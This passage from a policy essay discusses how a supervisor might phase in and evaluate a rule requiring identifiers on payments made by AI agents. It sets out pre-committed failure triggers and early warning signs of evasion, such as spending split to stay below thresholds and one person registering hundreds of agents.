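Phasing in the rule also delays protection for the late group, which will be hard to defend if an incident occurs there. A short delay is easier to justify, and the supervisor can still apply the most urgent safeguards, such as a way to stop a runaway agent, to everyone. No other change should take effect on the same day, or the supervisor will face the same problem as Australia, which changed two dark trading rules at once.

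### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

After a rule takes effect, the people who wrote it will be tempted to read any result as success. He and colleagues tried to guard against this by publishing their questions before the Chinese system launched, including how much misuse occurred and how often authorities traced an agent's owner. They committed to not treating a low number of traces as vindication, because it could equally mean that few people use the system or that it is too new to have attracted serious misuse.

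Their plan sets no schedule and names no result that would lead to a change, and they will be judging a system they built. A rule can be stricter by stating who will do the evaluation and what will happen. For the payment rule, the text might include the following triggers, where the numbers are only a starting point for discussion:

- If covered payments fall by more than 10% relative to the late group, and at least half of them reappear without an identifier, the supervisor must reconsider the record and the exemption before adding the late group.
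- If investigators can trace a smaller share of fraud cases than before the rule, the supervisor must propose a change within three months.
- If fewer than 80% of test payments produce matching records within five working days, providers and payment firms must adopt a common format.
- If a platform refuses more than a quarter of registered agents while admitting its own, the competition authority must investigate.

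The estimates will be uncertain, as they were for Europe's dark pool caps, so the rule should also specify how to handle uncertainty. If the plausible range includes both success and failure, extending the first phase is more sensible than choosing whichever end of the range is convenient.

Some warning signs will appear before a full evaluation is ready:

- **Covered volume falls but incidents don't.** This is the clearest sign that harmless users stopped or left while harmful activity continued. The supervisor should count incidents that victims report to their banks, because better logs could reveal more incidents even if the true number was falling.
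- **Payments gather just below a threshold.** A sudden increase in customers who spend €480 or €490 a month suggests that they are dividing their spending among payment firms.
- **People approve payments implausibly fast.** If most approvals take less than a second, the person is probably not checking anything, and firms may be using the click to claim that no agent made the payment.
- **Providers rename agents while payment patterns stay the same.** The activity hasn't moved, but its records may be disappearing.
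- **One verified person has hundreds of unrelated agents.** That person may be renting out an identity.
- **Requests for logs drift away from the rule's purpose.** If investigators mostly use payment records to pursue minor tax or immigration matters, honest users have a new reason to leave, and the supervisor should expect them to.
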